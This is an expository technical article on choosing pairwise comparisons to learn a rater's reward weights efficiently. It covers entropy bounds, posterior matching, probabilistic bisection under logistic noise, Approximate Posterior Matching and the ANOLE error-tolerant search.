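The same paper explains why low entropy doesn't ensure a small error. For the smooth, single-peaked posteriors that arise in its model, low entropy is equivalent to a small volume, but a region with a small volume can still be long. A posterior with standard deviations of 1 and 0.0001 in two directions has the same volume as one with 0.01 in both. The expected squared error is about 1 for the first and 0.0002 for the second.

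Entropy does set a limit in the other direction, since the error can't be small while the entropy is high. If k weights start out spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, Canal, Massimino and colleagues show that after n answers the expected squared error is at least

k × 2^(−2n/k) / (2πe).

This allows a full bit per answer. When each answer provides at most C bits, nC replaces n, so halving the typical error in every weight takes at least about k/C answers. At p = 0.2, that is 3.6 answers per weight, or about 14,700 answers per halving for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, if the asker needs to know all the weights.

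### Posterior matching in several dimensions

A sender who knows the message can use posterior matching in any number of dimensions. Ma and Coleman published the extension to multiple dimensions in 2011, and *Construction and Analysis of Posterior Matching in Arbitrary Dimensions via Optimal Transport* (Mesa, Ma and colleagues, 2019) develops it in full.

The sender of a single unknown number works from its percentile in the posterior, which the receiver knows nothing about yet. If there are several numbers, many reversible transformations would spread the posterior evenly over the message space again. Mesa and colleagues choose the one that moves the probability as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. This optimal transport problem has a unique solution once the designer decides how heavily to weight movement in each dimension. Different weightings give different schemes,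 and an extremely unequal one handles the dimensions one after another, which protects some parts of the message from errors better than others.

In one of their examples, a person uses a brain-computer interface to zoom in on a point in a picture. The person signals which of four quadrants contains the point, and the program stretches the picture so that the more probable regions take up more of it.

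As in one dimension, conveying C bits per use doesn't guarantee that the scheme recovers the message. Mesa and colleagues prove that it works at every rate below capacity if the transformed message never gets trapped in one part of the space, and that otherwise there is no rate at which it reliably recovers the message.

An asker can't use the scheme directly, because boundaries in the stretched picture are curved in the space of weights, and a comparison can only test a flat one. Canal and colleagues instead pick the example that comes closest to the channel's best input. When the chance of error follows a logistic curve, this rule balances two aims. It favors examples near the plane defined by the current estimate, whose labels are hard to predict, and examples along directions in which the posterior is still wide.

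They tested a common rule that uses only nearness to the current plane to show why the width matters. On an artificial dataset with dense clusters in the center and further points in the corners, this rule kept sampling the center and had not asked about any corner after 50 questions. The rule with both aims had explored the whole dataset by then.

### Weights without a scale

If the error probability is constant, comparisons can reveal the direction of θ but not its length, however well the asker chooses them. Doubling all of a rater's weights doubles θ·d but doesn't change its sign for any pair of options, so the probability of each answer stays the same. Comparisons also can't reveal a constant added to every reward, because it cancels in the difference between two options.

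Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat this as a general feature of learning from preferences, since even unlimited data can't separate reward functions that lead to identical preferences. They regard the ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in use. For example, doubling all the weights doesn't change which answer a program picks if it only has to pick the best one available. But it can change the choice if a developer subtracts the cost of producing an answer from its reward.

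The asker can set the length of θ by convention. In the first example the two weights add up to 1, and for the eight raters accuracy has a weight of 1, which also assumes that they all like accuracy. Without such a rule, the asker's uncertainty about the length stays the same as in the prior. The asker can learn the length from comparisons only if the error probability depends on how much better one option is than the other.

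### From information to correct predictions

Most users of a reward function care more about whether it predicts the rater's choices than about its entropy. Suppose the asker in the example of the eight raters is certain of a and b but knows nothing about c. The asker knows two of the three bits, but if the next pair trades only accuracy against originality, the asker may predict the choice no better than chance.

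Pallone and colleagues measure this with a random test question. After the last answer, the asker sees a new set of n options and guesses which one the rater truly prefers. Using Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates uncertainty to the chance of a wrong guess, they show that this chance is at least

(H − I − 1) / log₂ n.

H is the average entropy of the true answer to the test question before any learning, and I is the information gained about θ.

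With 16 options that are equally likely to be the favorite, H is 4 bits. At p = 0.2, five halving comparisons gain 1.39 bits, so the asker will still be wrong at least 40% of the time. After 11 comparisons, the bound drops below zero and no longer rules out any error rate. For a test question with two options, the kind of prediction reward models most often have to make, H is at most 1 bit, so the bound is never above zero. The bound also only sets a minimum error rate, so it doesn't show that an asker who has learned a lot will usually be right.

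Experiments are therefore needed to show whether halving leads to good predictions in practice. Pallone and colleagues compared entropy pursuit with knowledge gradient, a rule that chooses the question expected to most reduce the chance of error on a random test question asked immediately afterwards. They used the physics papers as options, described each paper by a short list of topic scores, and simulated readers with randomly drawn weights. In the main comparison, a reader gave the true preference with probability 0.7 and otherwise picked at random, so p = 0.15 for pairs. All test questions had two options.

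Across 100 simulated runs, each rule did only slightly better than the other on its own measure. This also held with different noise and different amounts of prior information. Entropy pursuit takes much less computation. With 15 papers to choose from, it evaluates 105 possible questions, while knowledge gradient checks each of those against 105 possible test questions. For the same amount of computing, entropy pursuit could consider 149 papers instead of 15. These results support halving as a practical substitute for minimising errors directly, though only for simulated readers who fit the assumed noise model exactly.

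The two measures did disagree about how many options to show. If a reader gives the true preference 70% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, moving from two options to three raises the capacity from 0.39 to 0.66 bits, so three options always look better by entropy. Predictions improved faster with three only when noise was low and the asker knew little in advance. In the noisiest simulations, three-way questions yielded nothing useful under either rule. People may also answer less reliably as the list of options grows, which the model does not account for. Pallone and colleagues advise against using entropy to choose the number of options and consider pairs the more robust choice.

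## What happens when close options draw near-random answers?

Most of the results so far assume that the rater errs equally often on every comparison. Real raters probably err more often when the options are close, because anyone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B. The ChatGPT users who judged the same pairs twice reversed themselves more often when they had called one answer only slightly better than the other.

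The usual way to describe such a rater is the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of choosing an option is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

chance of choosing A = f(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = β × (reward of A − reward of B).

L is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of A to the chance of B. At L = 0 the rater picks each option half the time. At L = 2 they pick A 88% of the time, and at L = −2 they pick B 88% of the time. The constant β measures the rater's consistency. A rater with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large β almost never makes a mistake.

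In the accuracy-and-brevity example, the difference in reward is w − t. If β = 10, a rater with w = 0.3 errs 12% of the time when the threshold t is 0.5 and 45% of the time when it is 0.32.

This rater is still a channel, but its input is a number, L, instead of a single bit. The noise term in the information gain formula changes from the constant h(p) to the average of h(f(L)) over the posterior. This average depends on which comparison the asker picks.

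### Two even splits, one nearly worthless

Each of the eight possible raters from the earlier example gives brevity a weight a of either 0.5 or 1.5 and accuracy a weight of 1. If option A is 0.4 better in brevity and 0.4 worse in accuracy, the difference in reward is 0.4a − 0.4, which is −0.2 when a = 0.5 and 0.2 when a = 1.5. With β = 10, the log-odds of choosing A are −2 and 2, respectively.

If both differences shrink to 0.04, the same four raters still prefer A, so the comparison still splits the posterior in half. But the log-odds are now only 0.2 or −0.2, and this comparison yields 0.007 bits, compared with 0.47 for the first. Under a constant error probability of 0.2, both would yield 0.278 bits.

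| A's advantage | A's loss in accuracy | Split | Log-odds | Gain if p = 0.2 | Gain if logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 in brevity | 0.4 | 4/4 | ±2 | 0.278 | 0.473 |
| 0.04 in brevity | 0.04 | 4/4 | ±0.2 | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 in each of the other three features | 0.6 | 4/4 | ±1 or ±3 | 0.278 | 0.301 |
| 0.2 in each of the other three features | 0.8 | 7/1 | 1, −1, −3 or −5 | 0.127 | 0.213 |

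An even split is therefore no longer enough to make a question informative. The 7/1 comparison is about 30 times as informative as the even split with tiny differences. Xing proves more generally that a label can have the maximum entropy of 1 bit and still carry arbitrarily little information about the difference in reward. In such cases, even someone who knew the rater's weights exactly couldn't predict the answer.

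Xing also shows that when the log-odds L are small, the number of labels needed to tell L from −L grows as 1/L². Learning which way a rater leans with 95% confidence takes three labels at log-odds of ±2 and about 270 at ±0.2.

Horstein's scheme leads to this kind of comparison because w − t approaches zero as the median approaches w. With β = 10 and belief spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first question yields 0.54 bits, more than any question could yield from the rater with p = 0.2. Once the asker has narrowed w to between 0.28 and 0.32, a question at the median yields only 0.0024 bits.

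Moving the threshold away from the median doesn't help. At t = 0.1, the rater would answer much more consistently, but a rater with w = 0.28 would pick A 86% of the time and one with w = 0.32 would pick it 90% of the time, so the answer barely distinguishes them and yields 0.0010 bits. The median is still the best threshold when the posterior is this narrow, but no available question yields much information.

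### How much slower the search becomes

Toxicologists face the same difficulty when they test different doses to find the one that kills half of a population, because the results are least decisive near that dose.

Ramdas and Singh (2015), in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, describe how quickly any method can find such a point. Suppose that the chance of a correct answer exceeds one half by an amount proportional to |t − w|^(k−1). The best possible error after T answers then shrinks like

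T^(−1/(2k−2)),

apart from logarithmic factors. A logistic rater has k = 2, because f(L) is close to ½ + L/4 when L is small. The error therefore shrinks like 1/√T, and the asker needs four times as many answers to halve it. If accuracy near the threshold rose with the square of the distance (k = 3), halving the error would take 16 times as many. A constant error probability corresponds to k = 1, where the formula no longer applies and the error can shrink exponentially.

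For the logistic rater, each answer at a threshold close to w adds about β²/4 to the posterior's inverse variance. After n such answers, the standard deviation is about 2/(β√n). The table compares this with the earlier estimates for a constant error probability.

| 95% margin of error for w | Answers if p = 0.2 | Answers if logistic, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | about 19 | about 60 |
| ±0.025 | about 23 | about 250 |
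| ±0.0125 | about 26 | about 980 |
| ±0.0039 (1 part in 128) | about 32 | about 10,000 |

A rough idea of w is still affordable, but the last few bits are extremely expensive.

An asker who kept using Horstein's update with a fixed p would also become overconfident, since each near-random answer would count as fairly reliable evidence. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, avoid this by repeating each question until the answers are decisive. The asker keeps a running score, adding 1 for every "higher" and subtracting 1 for every "lower". After m answers, the asker stops if the score is at least

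√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

in either direction, and takes the sign of the score as the verdict. The verdict is wrong with probability at most γ/2, however close the threshold is to w, as long as the two aren't equal. The asker then updates the belief once, as in Horstein's scheme, using a fixed error probability slightly above γ/2.

With γ = 0.4, each verdict has at least an 80% chance of being right. For the rater with w = 0.3 and β = 10, a verdict takes about a dozen answers when the threshold is 0.5 and about 1,700 when it is 0.32.

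Frazier and colleagues prove that the medians still converge to the true value exponentially in the number of verdicts. The medians converge exponentially in the number of answers only if accuracy stays above some fixed level greater than one half at every threshold other than the true value. When accuracy falls to one half at the true value, as it does for a logistic rater, verdicts take more and more answers to reach, and convergence is no longer exponential in the number of answers.

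What they prove instead concerns a weighted average of the thresholds, with more weight on those where the asker needed many answers, since a long test suggests that the threshold is close to w. For any ε between 0 and ½, they can choose the weights so that the error after T answers is at most of order

T^(−1/2+ε),

provided accuracy rises at least linearly with distance from the target. They conjecture that the true order for their method is T^(−1/2) ln T, slightly slower than 1/√T. Stochastic approximation, an older method that moves the estimate a small step after each noisy observation, achieves 1/√T under mild conditions. However, its speed depends on choosing good step sizes, and it doesn't produce a distribution over possible values.

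An asker who knows β can skip the repeated tests. Bayes' rule with the logistic curve accounts for how reliable each answer is, so an answer at a near-tie changes the posterior only slightly. An asker who doesn't know how accuracy varies has to estimate it from the answers, and *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) reports that this requires surprisingly large batches of repeated questions. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2018), in *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels*, reduce the number of questions needed by fitting a smooth curve to all the answers, so that answers at one threshold also help to estimate accuracy at nearby ones.

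### Settling for a near-tie

The asker may not need to find w so precisely. If the estimate is 0.32 and the true value is 0.3, the program predicts the wrong preference only for pairs with thresholds between the two. In the pairs described so far, the rater loses at most 0.02 in reward from such a mistake. Near-ties therefore slow learning where mistakes lose the least reward. The loss would be larger if developers later used the reward function to choose between options that differ much more than the ones the rater saw.

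Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, analyse a search in which the asker only needs to find, among n thresholds, one where the chance of either answer is within ε of one half. They assume only that the chance of hearing "A" changes in one direction as the threshold rises, so the curve need not be logistic.

The number of answers is then roughly log₂ n divided by the capacity of a binary symmetric channel with error probability ½ − ε. For small ε, that capacity is about 2.9ε² bits. With 128 thresholds and ε = 0.1, the main term is 7/0.029, or about 240 answers. For the rater with β = 10, a tolerance of 0.1 means finding w to within about 0.04. By the earlier estimate, that takes fewer than 100 answers. The guarantee requires more answers because it also covers raters who are barely better than chance at every threshold.

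Their algorithm asks about the median but updates as if every answer had an error probability of ½ − ε. When many thresholds are near-ties, the median moves among them and the posterior may never concentrate on one. Gretta and Price prove that a certain share of the thresholds visited will still be acceptable, and they run a second, much smaller search over a sample of the visited thresholds. In their experiments with ε = 0.1 and at least 1,000 thresholds, this took fewer answers than ordinary bisection with repeated questions, and with a billion thresholds it took less than half as many.

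### Making the trade-off larger

The asker can also make near-ties less common by choosing options that differ more. If option A beats option B by s(1 − t) in accuracy and loses by st in brevity, the difference in reward is

s(1 − t)w − st(1 − w) = s(w − t).

The threshold is still t, but the reward gap and the log-odds are s times as large. When L is small, the information gain grows as L², so doubling both differences makes an answer about four times as informative.

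Two pairs of answers can also test the same threshold but require very different numbers of responses, which may matter more in practice. A pair that differs by 0.7 in accuracy and 0.3 in brevity tests a threshold of 0.3. A pair that differs by 0.14 and 0.06 tests the same threshold with s = 0.2, so the asker would need about 25 times as many responses. Two options that a language model writes for the same prompt may often be that similar.

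As with numeric ratings, neither difference can exceed 1, so at t = 0.3, s can be at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43. An s of 1.43 reduces the 10,000 answers in the table to about 4,900, but is possible only if A is perfectly accurate and B scores zero. At t = 0.5, s can reach 2, which reduces the number of answers by three quarters. To keep the log-odds at ±2 when w differs from the threshold by only 0.02, s would have to be 10.

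Whether larger differences make raters more reliable is also an empirical question. Canal, Massimino and colleagues use a model with a noise constant that can vary from pair to pair, and they suggest three forms for it. If the constant is the same for all pairs, moving the options apart makes answers more reliable, as in the formula above. If it is inversely proportional to the distance between the options, moving them apart makes no difference. If it falls exponentially with that distance, reliability improves up to a point and then declines, which could happen if people struggle to compare things that have little in common.

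They also prove a lower limit on the information gained from a halving comparison. The limit rises with the noise constant multiplied by the posterior's spread across the cutting plane, which is a reason to choose halving comparisons with a wide spread. When the spread is wide, the rater probably has a clear preference, even though the asker can't tell which way it goes.

Making the trade-off larger won't help much if the rater overlooks it. In Xing's model, the log-odds are the difference in reward multiplied by the attention the rater gives to that comparison, so a large but hidden difference can still produce an answer close to a coin flip. Xing argues that clever question selection can't make up for missing attention if it leaves attention unchanged.

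When options have several features, the asker can adjust one of them to change how likely people are to choose each option. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments* (Kanninen, 2002) does this in market-research questions, while keeping the rest of the design close to a standard one. In the running example, an asker could make two answers very different in politeness and originality, then adjust their accuracy until the choice was hard to predict.

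*Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies similar reasoning to reward models for language models. It scores a set of comparisons by its Fisher information, which describes how precisely the answers determine the weights. Each comparison contributes the square of the feature difference (a matrix when there are several features) multiplied by f(L)(1 − f(L)). This last factor is largest when both answers are equally likely and close to zero when one is almost certain. Good comparisons therefore have large, varied feature differences and outcomes that are not obvious.

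A logistic rater's answers also carry information about the length of the weight vector, because larger weights make the rater more consistent. But a larger β has the same effect, so the answers can't show whether a rater cares more strongly or chooses more carefully. Near-ties reveal almost nothing about this combined scale. The most informative comparisons for estimating it have L close to ±2.4, where the rater picks the better option about 92% of the time.

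### The ideal input for a logistic rater

Canal and colleagues' method, Approximate Posterior Matching, combines the requirements for an even split and a clear preference. Like posterior matching, it starts from the input distribution that conveys the most information through the channel. They developed it for logistic regression, where an example x has a given label with probability f(θ·x). The channel's input is L = θ·x, and the size of θ absorbs the constant β.

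Without any limit on L, the best input would be plus or minus infinity with equal probability, which would convey a full bit. That would require infinitely large feature differences. Canal and colleagues therefore limit the average of L² to some value P, much as an engineer limits a transmitter's power. They prove that the best input under this limit is +√P or −√P, each with probability one half, and that the capacity is

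C = 1 − h(f(√P)).

With P = 4, the ideal input is ±2 and the capacity is 0.47 bits. With P = 0.04, the ideal input is ±0.2 and the capacity is 0.007 bits. The two brevity comparisons for the eight raters produce these inputs, so each does as well as any comparison with the same average L² could.

The proof first makes the distribution of L symmetric around zero. This raises the entropy of the answer to 1 bit and leaves the average noise unchanged, because h(f(L)) is the same for L and −L. The next step is to minimize the noise. Because h(f(L)) is a convex function of L², the average noise for a given average of L² is lowest when L² is constant. The noise also decreases as L² grows, so the best input uses all the available power and takes only the values +√P and −√P.

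A bell-shaped belief about L yields less information because it puts a lot of probability near zero. If L has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the average of L² is again 4, but the information gain is only 0.33 bits. When L is very small, the shape hardly matters. A bell-shaped belief with a standard deviation of 0.2 yields almost the full 0.007 bits.

### Why no comparison produces it

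To prove that no example can give L its ideal distribution, Canal and colleagues assume a log-concave prior, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. This includes bell-shaped and uniform distributions but excludes those with two separate peaks.

Under the logistic model, the probability of any answer is also a log-concave function of θ. Products of log-concave functions are log-concave, so the posterior remains log-concave after any number of answers. The distribution of θ·x is then log-concave too, for any example x. But the ideal distribution puts all its probability on two separate points, so it is not log-concave.

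An asker who thinks the rater might strongly prefer A or might strongly prefer B must also consider it possible that the rater is nearly indifferent. The eight raters are an exception because their weights can only be 0.5 or 1.5. When weights can take any value, exact posterior matching isn't possible with a logistic rater.

### Choosing the closest available input

Approximate Posterior Matching instead picks the example whose distribution of L is closest to the ideal one. Canal and colleagues measure closeness with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. To reach the two-point ideal, the cheapest way is to move everything above the median of L to +√P and everything below it to −√P. The squared distance is therefore

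average of L² − 2√P × (average distance of L from its median) + P.

If L has a bell-shaped distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, this becomes

m² + (σ − √(2P/π))² + (1 − 2/π)P.

The last term is the same for every example, so the rule ignores it and picks the example with the lowest value of

(μ·x)² + (√(xᵀΣx) − √(2P/π))².

Here μ is the posterior mean of the weights and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain each weight is and how the weights vary together. So μ·x is the log-odds the asker expects, and √(xᵀΣx) is the standard deviation of the log-odds.

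The two terms correspond to the rule's two aims, which are to get an answer that is hard to predict and to test a direction in which the posterior is still wide. For a bell-shaped posterior, the first term is zero exactly when the comparison is a halving comparison, so this part of the rule comes from Horstein. The second term is zero when the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 0.8√P. Below that level, it favors a wider spread, which makes the rater more likely to have a clear preference.

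Suppose √P is 2.5, so the target standard deviation is about 2. In one comparison, the asker expects log-odds of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. In another, the asker expects log-odds of 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and so thinks the rater will pick A with a probability of about 65%. A rule that looked only for the least predictable answer would choose the first. Approximate Posterior Matching scores the first at about 3.2 and the second at about 1.0, and it chooses the second because it prefers the lower score. This is the better choice, since the second comparison has an information gain of 0.31 bits and the first has only 0.007.

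A rater has no physical power limit as a transmitter does, so the method needs another way to set P. Canal and colleagues recalculate P before each question by multiplying the squared length of the longest example in the pool by the largest variance of the weights in any direction. The target is then about 80% of the largest standard deviation that any example could have. P falls as the posterior narrows. The rule therefore picks a good question from those available, but it can't stop the questions from becoming less informative.

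Canal and colleagues also prove that the chosen example's information gain falls short of the best available by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance. This bound explains why a smaller distance should help, but it doesn't guarantee much. For a bell-shaped distribution, the distance is always at least 0.6√P, and with the constant from their proof, the bound on the shortfall is larger than the capacity. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

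### Tests on classification data

Canal and colleagues tested the method on 14 two-class problems, each with between 417 and 1,608 examples. Eleven came from a public collection of machine learning datasets and included telling printed letters apart, recognising vehicles from their silhouettes, approving credit applications and classifying breast tumors as malignant or benign. The other three were artificial.

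In each trial, they used half of the examples as a pool for questions and the other half as a test set. The program started with one labelled example from each class. After each new label, it approximated the posterior with a bell-shaped distribution and retrained the classifier. They ran 150 trials per method and compared Approximate Posterior Matching with five alternatives:

| Method | How it picks the next example |
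|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Uncertainty | Nearest to the current boundary between the classes |
| MaxVar | Largest standard deviation of L |
| InfoGain | Largest information gain, estimated from 100 posterior samples |
| BALD | Largest information gain, estimated with a formula |

Approximate Posterior Matching was generally about as accurate as InfoGain and BALD with the same number of labels, and most of the active methods beat random selection. MaxVar did about as well as random selection, which suggests that a question needs an unpredictable answer as well as a wide spread. Uncertainty matched the more elaborate methods on several of the real datasets but did worse on two of the artificial ones, including the one where it never asked about the corners.

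The main exception was the task of telling Saabs from Opels, where Approximate Posterior Matching, MaxVar and random selection all did better than the methods that selected questions directly for information or uncertainty. To find out why, Canal and colleagues tested their rule with only one of its two terms at a time. It performed about as poorly as Uncertainty with only the first term, and about as well as MaxVar with only the second. The second term seems to explain the better results, although they examined this in only one dataset.

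These were classification datasets, so nobody was asked to state a preference. The method still applies to preferences because logistic choice is logistic regression on feature differences. The asker replaces the example x with d = x_A − x_B and treats "A" and "B" as the two classes. Canal and colleagues omit the constant term, which suits comparisons because swapping the two options should reverse the odds. But each example in the datasets had one fixed label, and the program never asked about it twice. The experiments therefore test how well the rule chooses examples, but not whether real raters' errors follow a logistic curve.

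Approximate Posterior Matching's main advantage over InfoGain was speed. On the letterDP dataset, which contains the letters D and P, it took 0.336 seconds to choose the first 40 examples, while InfoGain took 12.755 seconds, BALD 4.230 and Uncertainty 0.149. The difference was smaller when Canal and colleagues included the time for updating the posterior and retraining the classifier: Approximate Posterior Matching took 7.992 seconds and InfoGain 19.534. On the tumor data, BALD was faster overall than Approximate Posterior Matching, at 15.7 seconds against 18.1.

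With a pool of about 800 examples, even InfoGain takes only a third of a second to choose each question, far less than a person takes to answer it. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of options, so a thousand options form about half a million pairs. If selection time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, InfoGain would take more than three minutes per question, and Approximate Posterior Matching about five seconds.

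This advantage probably wouldn't last with the thousands of features in a language model, since the datasets had at most 30. Approximate Posterior Matching uses the full covariance matrix, so its work per candidate grows as d² for d features, while InfoGain's grows as 100d with 100 samples. With 4,096 features, d² is about 41 times 100d, so InfoGain could well be faster unless it needed far more samples or Approximate Posterior Matching used a simpler covariance matrix.

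## What happened when such query rules were tested on preferences?

A literature search found no study that used Horstein's scheme itself to learn a reward function from people's comparisons. People have used the scheme to control machines. Researchers have tried related rules on preferences, but mostly with simulated raters. The few designs in which real people answered carefully chosen comparisons used other rules.

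### People as transmitters

The most direct tests with people come from brain-computer interfaces, in which electrodes on the scalp record brain activity and a program turns it into commands. Engineers had already used posterior matching with these interfaces for typing and for planning a vehicle's path. In *A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control*, Canal, Diaz-Mercado and colleagues (2022) applied it to a swarm of small robots that arrange themselves into a shape. The operator has in mind one of 60 shapes, which have a fixed order, like words in a dictionary. The robots form the shape at the median of the posterior. The operator then imagines moving one hand if the target comes earlier and the other hand if it comes later, and the program updates the posterior.

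The order depends first on the shape's horizontal position, then on its vertical position, number of sides and size. To test whether people could learn it, the researchers had 150 online workers each sort 150 pairs of shapes by clicking. The median worker got 99.3% right. Accuracy didn't fall when two shapes differed only in size, the last feature in the order, so shapes close together in the order were as easy to sort as shapes far apart. Horstein's scheme needs this constant error probability, which preference raters probably don't have.

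Canal's 2021 thesis describes a test of the whole system, with Canal as the only operator. Over 70 trials with a simulated swarm, 21.8% of the commands were wrong, and the error rate rose towards 50% in the longest trials. The swarm still settled on exactly the right shape in 75.7% of trials, compared with 1.67% for a random guess. By the capacity formula, picking one of 60 shapes with a 21.8% error rate takes at least 24 commands on average. Canal attributes most of the errors to the decoding of brain signals, because the online workers had sorted only 4.2% of pairs wrongly.

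The operator's job is very different from a rater's. Canal knew the target throughout and could have named it, so the scheme only had to send a known message over a noisy channel, whereas a rater's errors arise in the judgment itself.

The thesis also uses the scheme to select an object in a photograph, with simulated users. The program shows an ellipse, and the user says whether the ellipse that best fits the object comes before or after it in an ordered list. Canal compared a coarse and a fine list with an older method in which the user says whether a particular pixel belongs to the object. The test data contained more than 280,000 outlined objects. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the selected region matched the object after 30 answers.

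| Method | Bits needed to pick one ellipse | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse list (600,000 ellipses) | 19.2 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Fine list (40 million ellipses) | 25.3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Pixel questions | – | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Capacity explains most of this pattern. Thirty answers can convey 30 bits without errors, 21.4 bits with 5% errors and 15.9 bits with 10% errors. The fine list therefore works best when the user makes no errors, but at a 5% error rate, 30 answers convey too few bits to identify an item on it, though still enough for the coarse list. The same choice arises in preference elicitation, where an asker who can pose only a few questions may do better with a rough set of candidate weights than with a precise one.

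### Real people and real trade-offs

Canal's thesis points out that few learning problems come down to finding one number by asking whether it is higher or lower. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes one that does, and it closely resembles the accuracy-and-brevity example. People choose between two classifiers, one of which raises more false alarms while the other misses more cases. The program uses each choice to select the next pair and stops when it has narrowed the person's trade-off to an interval no wider than 0.05. It needs up to three comparisons to halve the interval. The method is an ordinary binary search, so a wrong answer can rule out the true trade-off.

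*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes an experiment on who should get priority among COVID-19 patients. Its algorithm looks for the recommendation with the best worst-case value, given the answers so far, instead of halving a posterior. Participants answer some comparisons selected by the algorithm and some drawn at random. The program then computes one recommendation from each set of answers, and in the final question the participant chooses between the two. This design is a good way to compare query rules when nobody knows the participant's true reward function, and it would work equally well for Horstein's scheme.

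*A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) comes closest to the posterior matching scheme. Cao and Bayati first fit a predictive model to noisy data and reduce it to a few important features. They then refine its coefficients by probabilistic bisection, using evaluators' comparisons between predictions. They repeat some comparisons before moving to new ones, much as Frazier and colleagues do. If evaluators always beat chance by some fixed margin, the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

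Cao and Bayati tested this on predicting the outcomes of Kickstarter crowdfunding campaigns from about 9,800 features. With a fixed budget, replacing some labels with comparisons improved accuracy when labels were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as labels accumulated. The evaluators were simulated or language models, and crowdworkers took part only in a separate study that estimated how noisy labels and comparisons are. Cao and Bayati also distinguish their problem from reward learning, since they refine a model's parameters directly. An evaluator's accuracy is much easier to measure than a preference rater's, because the campaign's outcome eventually shows whether the forecast was right.

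### A game with a limited number of lies

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied an error-tolerant search to reward comparisons. Its method, ANOLE (Adaptation with Noisy OracLE), treats the questioning as a Rényi-Ulam game, in which one player thinks of an item and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie, up to an agreed number of times.

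To keep track of the game, ANOLE uses a quantity that Berlekamp introduced in 1968. A candidate's volume is the number of ways the remaining answers could turn out if that candidate were the true one and the lies stayed within the limit. With r questions and ℓ lies left, it is

volume = C(r, 0) + C(r, 1) + … + C(r, ℓ),

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the r answers are lies. A candidate that has already used up more lies than the limit allows has a volume of zero.

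Suppose the asker knows that w is either 0.2 or 0.8, has three questions, and expects at most one lie. Each candidate starts with a volume of 4, because there could be no lie or a lie in any one of the three answers. The asker sets the threshold at 0.5 and hears "higher". This answer is consistent with 0.8, which keeps a volume of 3 because there could still be no lie or a lie in either of the last two answers. If w is 0.2, the first answer was the lie and both remaining answers must be correct, so the volume of 0.2 falls to 1.

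| Answers at threshold 0.5 | Volume of 0.8 | Volume of 0.2 | Probability of 0.8 if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Higher | 3 | 1 | 80% |
| Higher, higher | 2 | 0 | 94% |
| Higher, lower | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Higher, lower, higher | 1 | 0 | 80% |

The volumes left by the two possible answers to a question always add up to the volume before it. Here the total is 8, and the question at 0.5 leaves 4 either way. A threshold of 0.9 would be a poor choice because both candidates predict "lower", and that answer would leave a volume of 6. Only the answer that neither candidate predicts would reduce it to 2. ANOLE picks the comparison that minimizes the larger of the two remaining volumes. This is the counterpart of a halving comparison, with volume in place of probability.

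The last column of the table comes from Bayes' rule with independent errors, as in Horstein's scheme. Both models put the same candidate ahead, but they differ on when the search is over. After "higher, higher", a limit of one lie leaves 0.8 as the only possible candidate. If errors are independent with p = 0.2, there is still a 6% chance that both answers were wrong, and over three questions the rater exceeds the limit 10% of the time. A limit on lies gives a guarantee whichever answers are lies, but only if the asker knows the limit, which seems hard to know for a person. Horstein's scheme never becomes certain, but it can recover from any number of errors given enough further questions.

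### ANOLE's results

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six tasks with simulated robots. The hidden reward function might favor running forwards or backwards, moving at a certain speed, heading in a certain direction or reaching a certain place. ANOLE had already been trained on many such tasks with known rewards. It had learned to describe each task with five numbers and to predict from them which of two recorded movements a rater would prefer. Every comparison therefore divided the candidate tasks into those for which ANOLE predicted "A" and those for which it predicted "B", even though it had no access to the new task's reward.

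The program had ten comparisons for each new task and allowed for two wrong answers, which gives each candidate an initial volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. Ten questions can at best reduce a total volume of 1,024 to 1, so Ren and colleagues started with 18 candidates (1,024 divided by 56, rounded down). Before each question, the program examined 100 random pairs of movements and used the pair that best balanced the volumes. At the end, it chose the candidate that contradicted the fewest answers.

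The simulated rater flipped each answer independently with probability 0.2, so its errors didn't follow ANOLE's own model. The chance of more than two flips in ten answers is 32%. Ten answers at that error rate also provide at most 2.8 bits of information, while identifying one of 18 candidates takes 4.2 bits. ANOLE could not have found the best candidate reliably, although a similar one may have worked nearly as well.

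Even so, ANOLE clearly outperformed random questions and a greedy bisection that ignored any candidate as soon as it contradicted an answer. Greedy bisection did as well as ANOLE when there were no errors, but fell further behind as errors became more common. These results support Horstein's approach of discarding nothing. They don't show that volumes are better than probabilities, because Ren and colleagues didn't test a method that halves a Bayesian posterior.

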